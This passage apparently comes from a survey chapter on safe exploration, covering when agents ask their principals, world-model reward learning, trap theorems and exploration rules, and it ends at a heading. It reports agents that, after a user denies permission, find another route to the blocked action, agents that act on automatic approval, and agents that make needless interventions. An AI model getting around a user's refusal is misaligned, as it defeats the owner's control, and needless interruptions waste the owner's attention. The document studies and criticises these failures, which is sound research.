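The reward model predicts these labels with the formula for human choice from the first section, with β = 1. It fits a label of 0.75 exactly when the first clip's total reward is about 1.1 higher than the second's. No finite difference fits a label of 1 exactly, so training on that label keeps increasing the difference. If the model currently predicts 0.5, a label of 1 produces a gradient twice as large as a label of 0.75 does, because the error is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

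Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safety. However, their proof concerns only the strength of the training signal and does not limit how often the agent will act unsafely, so the evidence for safety comes from their experiments.

For comparison, they trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's true rewards. It spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning and ended with an average score of around 2,800. The methods that used the world model took no unsafe steps on the real track during training, apart from the deliberate mistakes in the recordings. Among these methods, DROPJ's car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences alone, because it slowed down for bends, but it also scored significantly less than the best of them. Stating whether each clip was safe took people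 only slightly longer, at 7.9 seconds per comparison instead of 7.1 to 7.4. DROPJ needed 500 comparisons, or about 66 minutes of a person's time.

In the harder game, the designers could give each danger its own weight. When they gave potholes slightly less weight than grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and the reverse happened when they swapped the weights. When they gave collisions with other cars less weight, the collisions also pushed the car into potholes. A designer who ranks dangers needs to know how one danger can lead to another.

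### When the imagined world is wrong

In the simple game, DROPJ worked well even with a poor world model. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the model could barely reproduce a bend, but the car's score and safety fell only slightly. With 10 episodes, planning no longer worked. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both greatly reduced performance, probably because the reward model had learned to recognise the road by its grey colour and the grass by its green.

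These are averages over ordinary driving, and a world model is most likely to be wrong about the rare events that matter most. It can learn what a crash looks like only from recordings that contain something similar. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures and staged ones, such as a car stopping gently against foam or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. For a disaster that nobody can stage, such as driving off a cliff, they would treat being near the edge as unsafe, which works if the designer knows where the edge is. If the file assistant has never seen a record of someone losing an irreplaceable file, it is unlikely to imagine one and ask about it.

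A poor world model also wastes the labeller's time. Two people went through the same 600 comparisons for DROPJ, and one of them supplied the main set of answers. Both skipped 172 comparisons because the clips were ambiguous or contained things that the world model had wrongly generated.

When both people answered, they disagreed in about 2% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of those where both clips were safe. This is encouraging, because DROPJ can tolerate many errors about which safe clip is better but few about safety. Its results got only slightly worse when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs. It broke down when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

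However, both people were judging imagined clips, so their agreement doesn't show that they would judge the real events the same way. Someone who watches a blurry car drift onto the grass has nothing at stake, and an owner who approves an imagined clean-up may picture the wrong files. Neither study compared judgements of imagined behaviour with judgements of the same behaviour in reality. Reddy and colleagues also noted that people may be unable to give meaningful judgements of long and complex tasks, such as running a public transport system or planning a course of drug treatment.

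### When language-model agents ask

An agent based on a language model can simply ask its principal in words. It then has to recognise which gaps in its knowledge matter. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ASK, RELAX, OR ACT?*, turned this into a test with three rules:

- If at least one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, the agent should take it without asking.
- If every possible preference can be satisfied but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask.
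- If no action meets the stated requirements, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

In one example, four people are choosing an apartment. They have agreed to pick the one whose worst ranking by any of them is best:

| Apartment | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| B | 4th | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
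| C | 2nd | 4th | 2nd | 4th | 4th |
| D | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 4th |

Apartment A wins. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether person 1 prefers A or C. A wins either way, so the agent should choose A without asking. If it doesn't know whether person 1 prefers A or B, it should ask, because B would win if person 1 preferred it.

Now suppose the agent knows all the rankings, but the rent must be at most 7,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes. No apartment qualifies, so asking about preferences would not help. The agent should propose raising the rent limit to 10,000, which allows C, or the commute limit to 52 minutes, which allows D.

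Li and colleagues built such tasks in matched pairs and compared four models on 4,320 of them. The agent should act in one task of each pair and ask or propose a change in the other, so an agent that always asks can't get both right.

| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct | Decision and content both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
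| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

The low figures in the last column are due in large part to instructions that did not specify the answer format clearly. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to propose a change in all 720 tasks that called for one, but the checker rejected every answer because the resulting action was not in the expected field. On a subset of the tasks, clearer instructions raised its share of accepted answers from 50.8% to 94.4%.

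The wrong decisions were mostly needless interventions. GPT-6 Astra made an error in 14% of the tasks where it should have acted without intervening and in under 1% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 22% and 4%. Decisions improved when the models also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6% with both this requirement and the clearer format. A designer could require an agent to give such evidence before it interrupts anyone.

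The rule for asking does not depend on probabilities. One possible owner of the 1,000 files would want them deleted and the other would want them left alone, so the file assistant should ask even if it is 99.9% sure that the owner wants them deleted. At that probability, the calculation in the previous section would favour deleting without asking (9.79) over asking first (8.99). The rule protects the owner from an overconfident assistant, but only if the list of possible preferences is complete.

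In longer jobs, agents often ask too few questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models, all older than the main ones Li and colleagues tested, through 100 sessions each of workplace tasks with missing details. The models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the job, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, an agent clearing a drive could already have deleted hundreds of files.

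This is compatible with the finding that models ask too much. Li and colleagues' prompts listed asking as a possible answer, whereas an agent in the middle of a long job has to notice for itself that something is missing.

A high rate of asking is not good in itself either. *LHAW* (2026), the source of the tasks in that experiment, also measures how much each question improves the result. *AM-Bench* (2026) varies the harness, the software that gathers a model's context and runs its tools, across 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous details. The same harness change could help one model and hurt another, so a designer should test the combination of model and harness that people will use.

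Telling an agent to ask more may have little effect. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, prompts about asking changed the number of questions two small open models asked by at most 0.3 per episode. An instruction to ask when unsure raised their scores by 3 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

### The principal's attention

If the file assistant asked about every file separately and the owner spent eight seconds on each, the questions would take more than two hours. The owner would probably stop reading them long before the end. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which sorts an agent's actions into those to carry out, ask about or refuse, cites older research showing that people who see many confirmation requests become used to alarms and start to trust the machine too readily.

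*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action went ahead on automatic approval. Some users had switched off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. When a user approves such a command, the agent learns almost nothing about what they want.

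The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped checks when short of time. They did pay attention to whether they could undo an action, and the paper suggests reserving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. The file assistant could follow this by moving files to the bin without a prompt and asking one well-explained question before emptying the bin.

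An irritated answer can also mislead an agent in later tasks. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a to-do file. The agent asks for confirmation because the deletion is irreversible, and the user tells it to just handle the task and not ask. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. The user was talking about one minor chore, but the note could discourage the agent from asking before it deletes something important.

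Agents can also interpret a refusal too narrowly. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that looked for another way to do something after the user denied permission, and some felt this was a serious breach of trust. If the owner refuses a command that would delete a folder, they most likely want to keep the folder, so the assistant should not try to delete it with a different command.

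## Checking whether safe exploration is possible

An agent won't learn everything by asking, watching and imagining, so it may have to learn some things by trying them. Before allowing this, a designer needs to know whether any algorithm could explore safely in that setting. No algorithm can do so without further assumptions.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the file assistant finds two unlabelled commands in an old backup program, one that permanently protects the owner's files and one that permanently destroys them. The assistant can't work out which is which from anything it has seen, and it has nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

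Suppose the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent has 1,000 steps and uses the first to choose. A wrong choice produces a regret of 999. If the agent picks the first command with probability p, its expected regret is 999 × (1 − p) when that command is the good one and 999 × p when it is the bad one. At least one of these is 499.5 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee less. This bound grows linearly with the number of steps, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

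Suppose the agent has a harmless third option, which is to leave both commands alone and earn 0.5 per step. If it always does this, it never ends up in Hell, but it also never reaches Heaven, so its regret is about 500. An agent with a harmless option can therefore stay safe by not exploring, but it cannot also guarantee that it will do well.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that traps rule out sublinear regret even when the agent considers only finitely many environments; two environments are enough here.

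### Agents that must try everything

One response is to require only asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually does as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. Sublinear regret is stricter, because it requires the agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality is a weak standard because, as Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs* (2017), every policy meets it once the agent is in a trap.

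Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this standard is dangerous. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1 as time goes on

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the agent's expected future reward, and V\*(h) is the expected future reward under the best policy from the same point. Both values lie between 0 and 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of what happens in it.

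Their theorem states that, for such an agent in an environment without a Heaven, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

The event may be the agent's own destruction. If that becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to do so. Likewise, an assistant with this guarantee would eventually either delete every file on its owner's drive or lose the ability to, perhaps because the owner had withdrawn its access.

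The "No Heaven" assumption is that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value close to 1 and keeps it there. The agent may still get the maximum reward on many individual steps. Without this assumption, an agent that had found a way to get near-perfect reward forever could safely stop exploring.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the agent must keep trying everything:

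1. Suppose the agent gets endless opportunities to run an unknown command but runs it only five times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, which brings perfect reward forever. This environment is computable too, so the guarantee covers it.
3. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments.
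4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up an opportunity worth 1, while its own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of attempts and for any computable course of action. The second part of the proof assumes that the agent's destruction remains accessible. Some course of action then causes it with probability at least ε on each attempt, so the agent survives N separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

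The theorem doesn't limit when the destruction happens, so it could come after centuries of useful work. The theorem also doesn't apply exactly to any real assistant, because no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, according to a proof cited in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). But the theorem's proof uses only environments in which one more attempt brings perfect reward, so a guarantee that covers fewer environments is just as dangerous if it still covers these. Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker version for agents whose average gap goes to zero.

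An agent can escape this result by giving up the guarantee. In one of their examples, a Bayesian agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 0.5 to its giving 0 forever. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only about 1%. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

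Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable, although the agent may be missing something. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but he was bothered that he could not settle the question.

An agent can also explore too little, as the one with the dogmatic prior does. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) considers an agent that judges each action by the low end of the results it thinks possible. Suppose the agent believes a test has a 10% chance of turning out badly, and judges it by the result at the 5th percentile. It will treat the bad result as certain and keep choosing a safe action that teaches it nothing. If the test would in fact have gone well, the agent's regret grows linearly. The paper calls this a self-confirming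 trap and recommends adjusting the degree of caution as the agent learns.

### Two theorems about caution

Most agents start with more than two unlabelled commands. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that can always do nothing and has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For example, the file assistant might have a clean-up routine that works on ordinary drives. For each new drive, it can run the routine (commit) or leave the drive alone (abstain).

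Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The distance ‖x‖ measures how much the drive x differs from an ordinary one, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Committing is worthwhile at distance 0. An assistant that abstains doesn't find out what the routine would have done.

The first theorem is that an agent that commits on the first round whatever the input can have infinite expected regret. The proof works for any distribution of inputs with an infinite expected distance, such as this one:

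1. Let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, which is therefore infinite.
2. Let committing on drive x earn 1 − L‖x‖. This meets all the conditions, since it is 1 for an ordinary drive and falls by L per unit of distance.
3. The agent could have earned 0 by abstaining, so its regret for committing is at least L‖x‖ − 1.
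4. Its expected regret on the first round is therefore at least L times the expected distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Regret in later rounds cannot be negative, so the total is infinite too.

The same holds if the agent commits with some fixed probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds before first committing. Standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every option once, have this problem. To avoid it, an agent has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before it commits.

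The infinite expected regret depends on extremely rare and strange drives. If L = 1 and no drive can be further away than 2^20 (about a million), with all the remaining probability placed at that distance, the expected regret of the first commitment is only 20. This is still 20 times the most that a commitment can earn.

The second theorem is that if every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, however cautious it is. Liaw and Plaut place every input at distance T, where T is the number of rounds. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the proof goes as follows:

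1. Every drive is at distance 1,000. In one possible world, committing is harmful and earns 1 − 1,000 = −999. In another, it is useful and earns 1. Both worlds fit what the agent knows about ordinary drives.
2. A fair coin decides which world the agent is in. Until it commits, it learns nothing about the result of the coin toss, so the chance that it ever commits is the same in both worlds.
3. If it does commit, there is a 1/2 chance that the world is the harmful one, where a single commitment produces a regret of 999. The expected regret is at least 499.5.
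4. If it never commits, there is a 1/2 chance that it misses a reward of 1 in each of 1,000 rounds. The expected regret is 500.
5. The overall expected regret is a weighted average of these two cases, so it is at least 499.5. In at least one of the two worlds, the agent's expected regret must be that high.

For other values, the bound is the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, and both grow linearly with T. The published proof multiplies this bound by the probability of committing or of not committing, whichever is smaller, and that probability could be zero. Taking the weighted average instead gives the full bound.

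Two simple strategies show how little the agent can do, even if one trial is enough to reveal which world it is in:

| Strategy | Regret if committing is harmful | Regret if committing is useful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit once, then do whatever proved better | 999 | 0 | 499.5 |
| Never commit | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

The averages are almost equal, but one strategy risks a disaster and the other only misses opportunities. A designer may care about this difference, which regret does not capture. Liaw and Plaut themselves advise abstaining every time in such settings.

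The result also depends on how long the agent will work. A loss of 999 is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but averages less than 0.001 per round over a million. Extra time doesn't help an agent caught in a true trap, but Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable if the agent continues for long enough. They give a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs.

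### Three definitions of safe exploration

A designer who can't have low regret in every possible environment may still be able to require something more specific. In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed three definitions of safe exploration, each of which must hold with a probability that the user chooses. They give different verdicts on the earlier example in which the assistant deletes one file as a test:

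| Definition | Moldovan and Abbeel's example | Is the trial deletion safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can always get back to where it started | A crawling robot at an earthquake site must not get stuck in rubble | No, because the assistant cannot restore the file |
| The expected reward stays above a minimum | A chemical plant that experiments with its process must still cover its expenses | Yes, if the minimum is 0, because the plan has an expected value of 8.98 |
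| The agent stays within a set of states that an expert has specified | A robot helicopter keeps to angles and speeds from which it would land safely if its controls shut down | Only if the expert allows deletions from that folder |

The minimum-reward definition suits a business that can absorb some losses, but it permits a disaster if the disaster is unlikely enough. The definition that requires the agent to be able to get back to where it was forbids even deleting a worthless file. An expert's list can avoid both problems if the situation is simple enough for the expert to describe.

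Under all three definitions, the agent picks the policy that explores most among those whose expected safety score is at least b. For the definition based on getting back, the score is the probability that the agent takes only actions it can eventually undo. Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all large cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a conservative approximation that is about as easy to compute as an ordinary plan. If no policy meets that threshold, the agent gives up exploring and makes itself as safe as it can.

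The tests used grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares next to it. R-max, a standard algorithm that rewards visits to unknown places, got trapped on one map and made two irreversible moves on another. The safe version moved only when the map it had built so far showed a way back. It still explored every square it could reach and return from.

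This agent avoids the Heaven or Hell problem because it can see a cliff before stepping off it. The file assistant has the same advantage if it can find out whether a command has an undo function before running it.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier guarantees by the assumption that gets each of them past the Heaven or Hell problem. Liaw and Plaut do the same for settings where the agent has a safe fallback. A designer can use such a list to see what a guarantee depends on and whether it applies to their own agent:

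| Assumption | What it makes possible | How a designer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can recover from every error, or the environment resets | It can try everything and still have sublinear regret | Carry out the worst actions in a copy of the environment and try to undo them, including outside effects such as sent emails |
| The agent knows the safety constraint | It doesn't have to find out by trial which actions are catastrophic | Go through past accidents and see whether the constraint would have prevented each one |
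| The agent has a fallback action that meets the constraint with known slack | It can learn an unknown constraint without violating it | Measure the harm the fallback does over many runs, and work out the most harm that one step could do |
| Similar situations have similar outcomes | It can judge untried cases from nearby ones, if it also has a fallback or a mentor | Look for cases that the agent treats as similar but that turned out very differently |
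| A safe mentor is available | It can learn which actions are dangerous without trying them | Test the mentor on rare and dangerous cases, and measure how quickly they respond |

Recoverability is the most powerful of these assumptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that in recoverable environments, a form of asymptotic optimality is enough to give sublinear regret. An agent can meet the first standard but not the second only if it can do lasting damage while it learns.

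Slack is the difference between the harm that the constraint allows and the harm that the fallback does. Suppose the constraint allows an average harm of 0.05 per step, the fallback does 0.01, and an untried policy could do at most 1. If the agent uses the untried policy with probability p and the fallback otherwise, it meets the constraint as long as

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.01 ≤ 0.05

This allows p up to about 4%. If the fallback's harm were 0.03, the limit would be about 2%, and if it were 0.05, the agent could not explore at all. If the untried policy could do unlimited harm, no positive p would be safe. The constraint covers only expected harm, so satisfying it doesn't justify a 4% chance of destroying something irreplaceable.

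*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) shows how a known safe policy can serve as the fallback. The agent switches to this policy whenever its next action might be unsafe given what it doesn't yet know, and the paper proves a limit on how often the agent switches. Some guarantees of this kind require more than a known safe policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines two methods that learn an unknown constraint without outside help. Both assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, that the environment resets periodically, and that the agent can observe the safety cost of its actions.

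Plaut, Zhu and Russell also showed that having a mentor is not enough. In their model, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is the product of its chances at each step. An agent with a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps has a summed risk of √T, which is sublinear. But over 10,000 steps, that agent has a 1% risk at each step and practically no chance of getting through them all. The total risk therefore has to approach zero, not just the average risk per step.

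They proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. Two further assumptions together restore a guarantee:

- The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one.
- The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm.

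Neither assumption is sufficient without the other.

The similarity assumption is hard to check because it depends on how the agent describes each situation. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, the agent would need a description in which these two cases look different. On the owner's drive, one file might be the only signed copy of a contract, and another with nearly the same name and size might be a discarded draft. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar cases reliably, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem.

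### Is safety possible only in the long run?

Researchers also disagree about how strong a guarantee to aim for. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argued that even a well-designed agent that learns human values cannot be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Such an agent could learn almost any set of values from the right observations, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of writing exactly this sequence.

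Cohen thought the agent would probably still be safe in the long run, because the rate of such errors settles at a low level that a competent learner can correct for. He was also willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. He used the example to ask whether designers could hope to prove anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

One commenter objected to the title because the argument shows only that nobody yet had a stronger result for value learning. The commenter suggested that a "probably approximately correct" bound should be available. Under such a bound, the agent is within a margin ε of optimal by time T with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ shrinks as T grows. A designer could use this to work out how long to wait, which an asymptotic result doesn't allow. Another reply pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, which has a regret bound if the agent can hand decisions to an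 advisor who never falls into traps and sometimes takes the best action.

These replies answer Cohen's question only for restricted settings. The commenter who proposed the bound conceded that an agent in fully general environments probably can't do better than asymptotic optimality. A bound that starts at time T also doesn't limit the harm done before then, so it protects the owner's files only if the agent can recover from its early mistakes or has help avoiding them.

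Finite-time bounds can also be too loose to be useful. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions the agent asks a mentor grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With 10 features and a million steps, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound allows about 530,000 questions.

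The participants also disagreed about whether the stronger assumptions are realistic. One suggestion was to assume that a baseline policy never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. The objection was that this is usually impossible in the real world, and the reply was that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences.

That may be true of most actions, but an agent takes many of them. If each of 1,000 reasonable-looking deletions independently has a 0.1% chance of destroying something important, the probability of at least one such loss is 63%.

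## Choosing how exploratory actions are drawn

A designer who lets an agent explore also has to choose a rule for picking exploratory actions. Most of the common rules use chance, although a perfect planner would not need it. The expected value of a random choice is an average of the options' values, so it can't be higher than the value of the best option. In the file example, asking the owner is worth 8 and deleting one file as a test is worth 8.98, so tossing a coin between them is worth 8.49.

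Real agents choose exploratory actions at random partly because drawing a random number takes almost no computing. A full value-of-information calculation takes far more. If an agent has 50 actions, can make 10 different observations after each one and plans five steps ahead, the calculation has to cover about 31 trillion sequences of actions and observations.

Choosing actions at random also prevents confounding, where something that influenced the agent's choice also influenced the result. If the assistant moves the 50 oldest files to the bin and the owner restores one, the assistant learns little about the newer files, because a file's age affected both whether the assistant moved it and whether the owner still needed it. If it moves 50 files at random and the owner restores five, it can estimate that the owner needs about 10% of the files on the drive, with a standard error of about 4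 percentage points.

Choosing actions at random can also protect an agent against the worst case. In the Heaven or Hell problem, deciding by coin toss halves the largest possible expected regret, from 999 to 499.5.

### Rules that add noise

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the agent picks one of its actions at random, giving each the same chance. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. If a fraction f of the actions are fatal and the best-looking action is not among them, the chance of at least one fatal action in T steps is

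1 − (1 − ε · f)^T

If ε = 1% and 1 action in 50 is fatal, the risk of taking a fatal action while exploring is only 1 in 5,000 per step, but about 86% over 10,000 steps. The rule ignores what the agent knows about its untried actions. Even if the agent has good reason to think that a command will wipe the drive, it is as likely to pick that command as any other when it explores.

Designers can reduce ε over time. With ε = 1/t at step t, the chance that the agent has taken a fatal action is about 18% after 10,000 steps and 25% after a million, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Yet the agent may still explore too little, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it can miss things that become visible only at ever longer intervals. For example, if a useful command works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will make just one exploratory choice at those steps on average, however long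 it runs. With 50 actions to choose from, it will probably never try the command when it works.

Boltzmann sampling takes the agent's estimates into account:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. This is the formula for human choice from the first section, with 1/τ in place of β. If the estimated values of two actions differ by 1 and τ is 0.1, the agent picks the worse one about 4.5 times in 100,000. Over 10,000 steps, it still has a 36% chance of picking that action at least once. If the agent knows the worse action is a disaster, the gap will be larger and the risk much smaller. With a gap of 5, the agent would practically never pick it.

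But the agent has to know about the gap first. Before it has learned anything, both actions have the same estimated value, so it picks the worse one half the time. An agent that relies on experience can learn that an action is fatal only by taking it. The agent is also more likely to choose badly when there are more bad options. If 1,000 commands are each worse than the best one by 0.5, the agent will pick one of them 87% of the time at the same temperature.

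An entropy bonus has a similar effect. The agent maximises its expected reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is exactly Boltzmann sampling.

The bonus belongs to a family of methods that penalise an agent for departing from a base policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the base policy's probability of each option by the exponential of the option's reward, then rescales the results. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) notes that learning with an entropy bonus is a special case in which the base policy chooses among all actions with equal probability.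 The penalty then keeps the agent close to an untrustworthy policy.

An entropy bonus can make a trap attractive if the agent also receives the bonus for later steps. Suppose an agent has ruined a database and can still run 50 commands, all equally useless. If τ is 0.1, choosing among them at random earns a bonus of 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39 per step. The agent will therefore prefer the ruined database to a careful routine that earns 0.3 per step but allows only one safe command at a time.

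### Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling to learn preferences draws a reward function r from its posterior and takes the action a with the highest r(a). A hypothesis with a probability of 2% therefore determines 2% of the agent's choices.

Suppose the file assistant gives a probability of 2% to the hypothesis that its owner wants everything deleted, and nothing it observes changes this. Under Thompson sampling, the chance that it acts on the hypothesis at least once in 50 draws is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An assistant that maximises expected value would never do so, because deleting all the files has an expected value of 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 200 = −195.8. With Thompson sampling, the chance of a wrong deletion would be the same if its value were −1,000,000 instead of −200, because the assistant considers only the hypothesis it has drawn.

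If the assistant can learn from harmless evidence between draws, and its belief in the hypothesis halves after each draw, the chance that it ever acts on the hypothesis falls from 64% to about 4%. Thompson sampling is therefore much safer for an agent that also learns by asking questions and observing.

In general environments, the Thompson sampling agent that Cohen and colleagues describe acts on each hypothesis it draws for increasingly long periods. The true hypothesis never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps returning to it and learns what the best policy does. If a false hypothesis predicts an even better outcome, the agent will eventually draw it and test the prediction. This helps the agent find better policies, but it also leads the agent to test false predictions about traps.

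### Bonuses for information and disagreement

An agent can also seek out information directly. The information gain from an observation o is

Σ w(ν | o) · log( w(ν | o) / w(ν) )

where w(ν) is the probability of hypothesis ν before the observation and w(ν | o) is its probability afterwards. The agent averages this over the observations that an action might produce. It can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because then it would already have changed them, but it can predict how far.

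Cohen and colleagues describe two agents that explore this way. BayesExp explores whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, while Inq explores with a probability that depends on the gain. Their own agent, Mentee, uses a similar measure to decide when to let a mentor act. All three agents start with a finite amount to learn, so they explore less and less. The decline comes too late to protect BayesExp and Inq, which keep trying everything and are subject to the theorem on destruction and incapacitation.

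Information gain doesn't account for harm. If the file assistant is 90% sure that its owner wants the files deleted, a truthful answer from the owner provides 0.47 bits on average. The two unlabelled commands in the backup program are equally likely to be the good one, so running either provides one bit. An assistant that only maximises information gain will therefore run one of the commands before asking its owner anything.

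Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, aimed the bonus at what people want. Older bonuses reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited or cannot predict, which mostly teaches it how the world works. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on a teacher's comparisons of behaviour and rewards the agent for doing things on which the models disagree:

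total reward = mean prediction + β_t · standard deviation of the predictions

The weight of the bonus, β_t, shrinks by a fixed percentage at each training step. The teacher then compares more of the disputed behaviour, and the models improve.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot arms with a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. RUNE raised the success rate from 80% to 90% on a sweeping task with 5,000 comparisons, and from 64% to 80% on a door-unlocking task with 2,500. These figures are averages over only five runs, and the runs varied widely. The 80% on the door task has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The experiments didn't measure damage, so they don't show what the bonus does near a trap.

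A calculation for the file assistant shows the danger:

| Action | Three models' predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | With a bonus of 0.5 × deviation | With a penalty of 0.5 × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a folder to the bin | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Delete it permanently | 0.9, 0.6, −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.59 | −0.19 |

The assistant would use the bin if there were no bonus, but with the bonus it deletes the folder precisely because one of the models predicts a disaster. If the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 0.1% per step, the assistant will keep preferring deletion for about 160 steps.

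ReQueST used the same kind of disagreement to choose which imagined behaviour to show the user, so it could ask about the folder without deleting it. Later work has also penalized uncertainty instead of rewarding it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies language models that generate several answers and return the one with the highest predicted reward. It lowers the predicted reward of answers unlike the model's typical ones, because the reward model's errors are more likely to go unnoticed in those answers. This makes the choice more cautious, but an agent that avoids whatever it is unsure about learns less from its own actions.

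### Quantilisation

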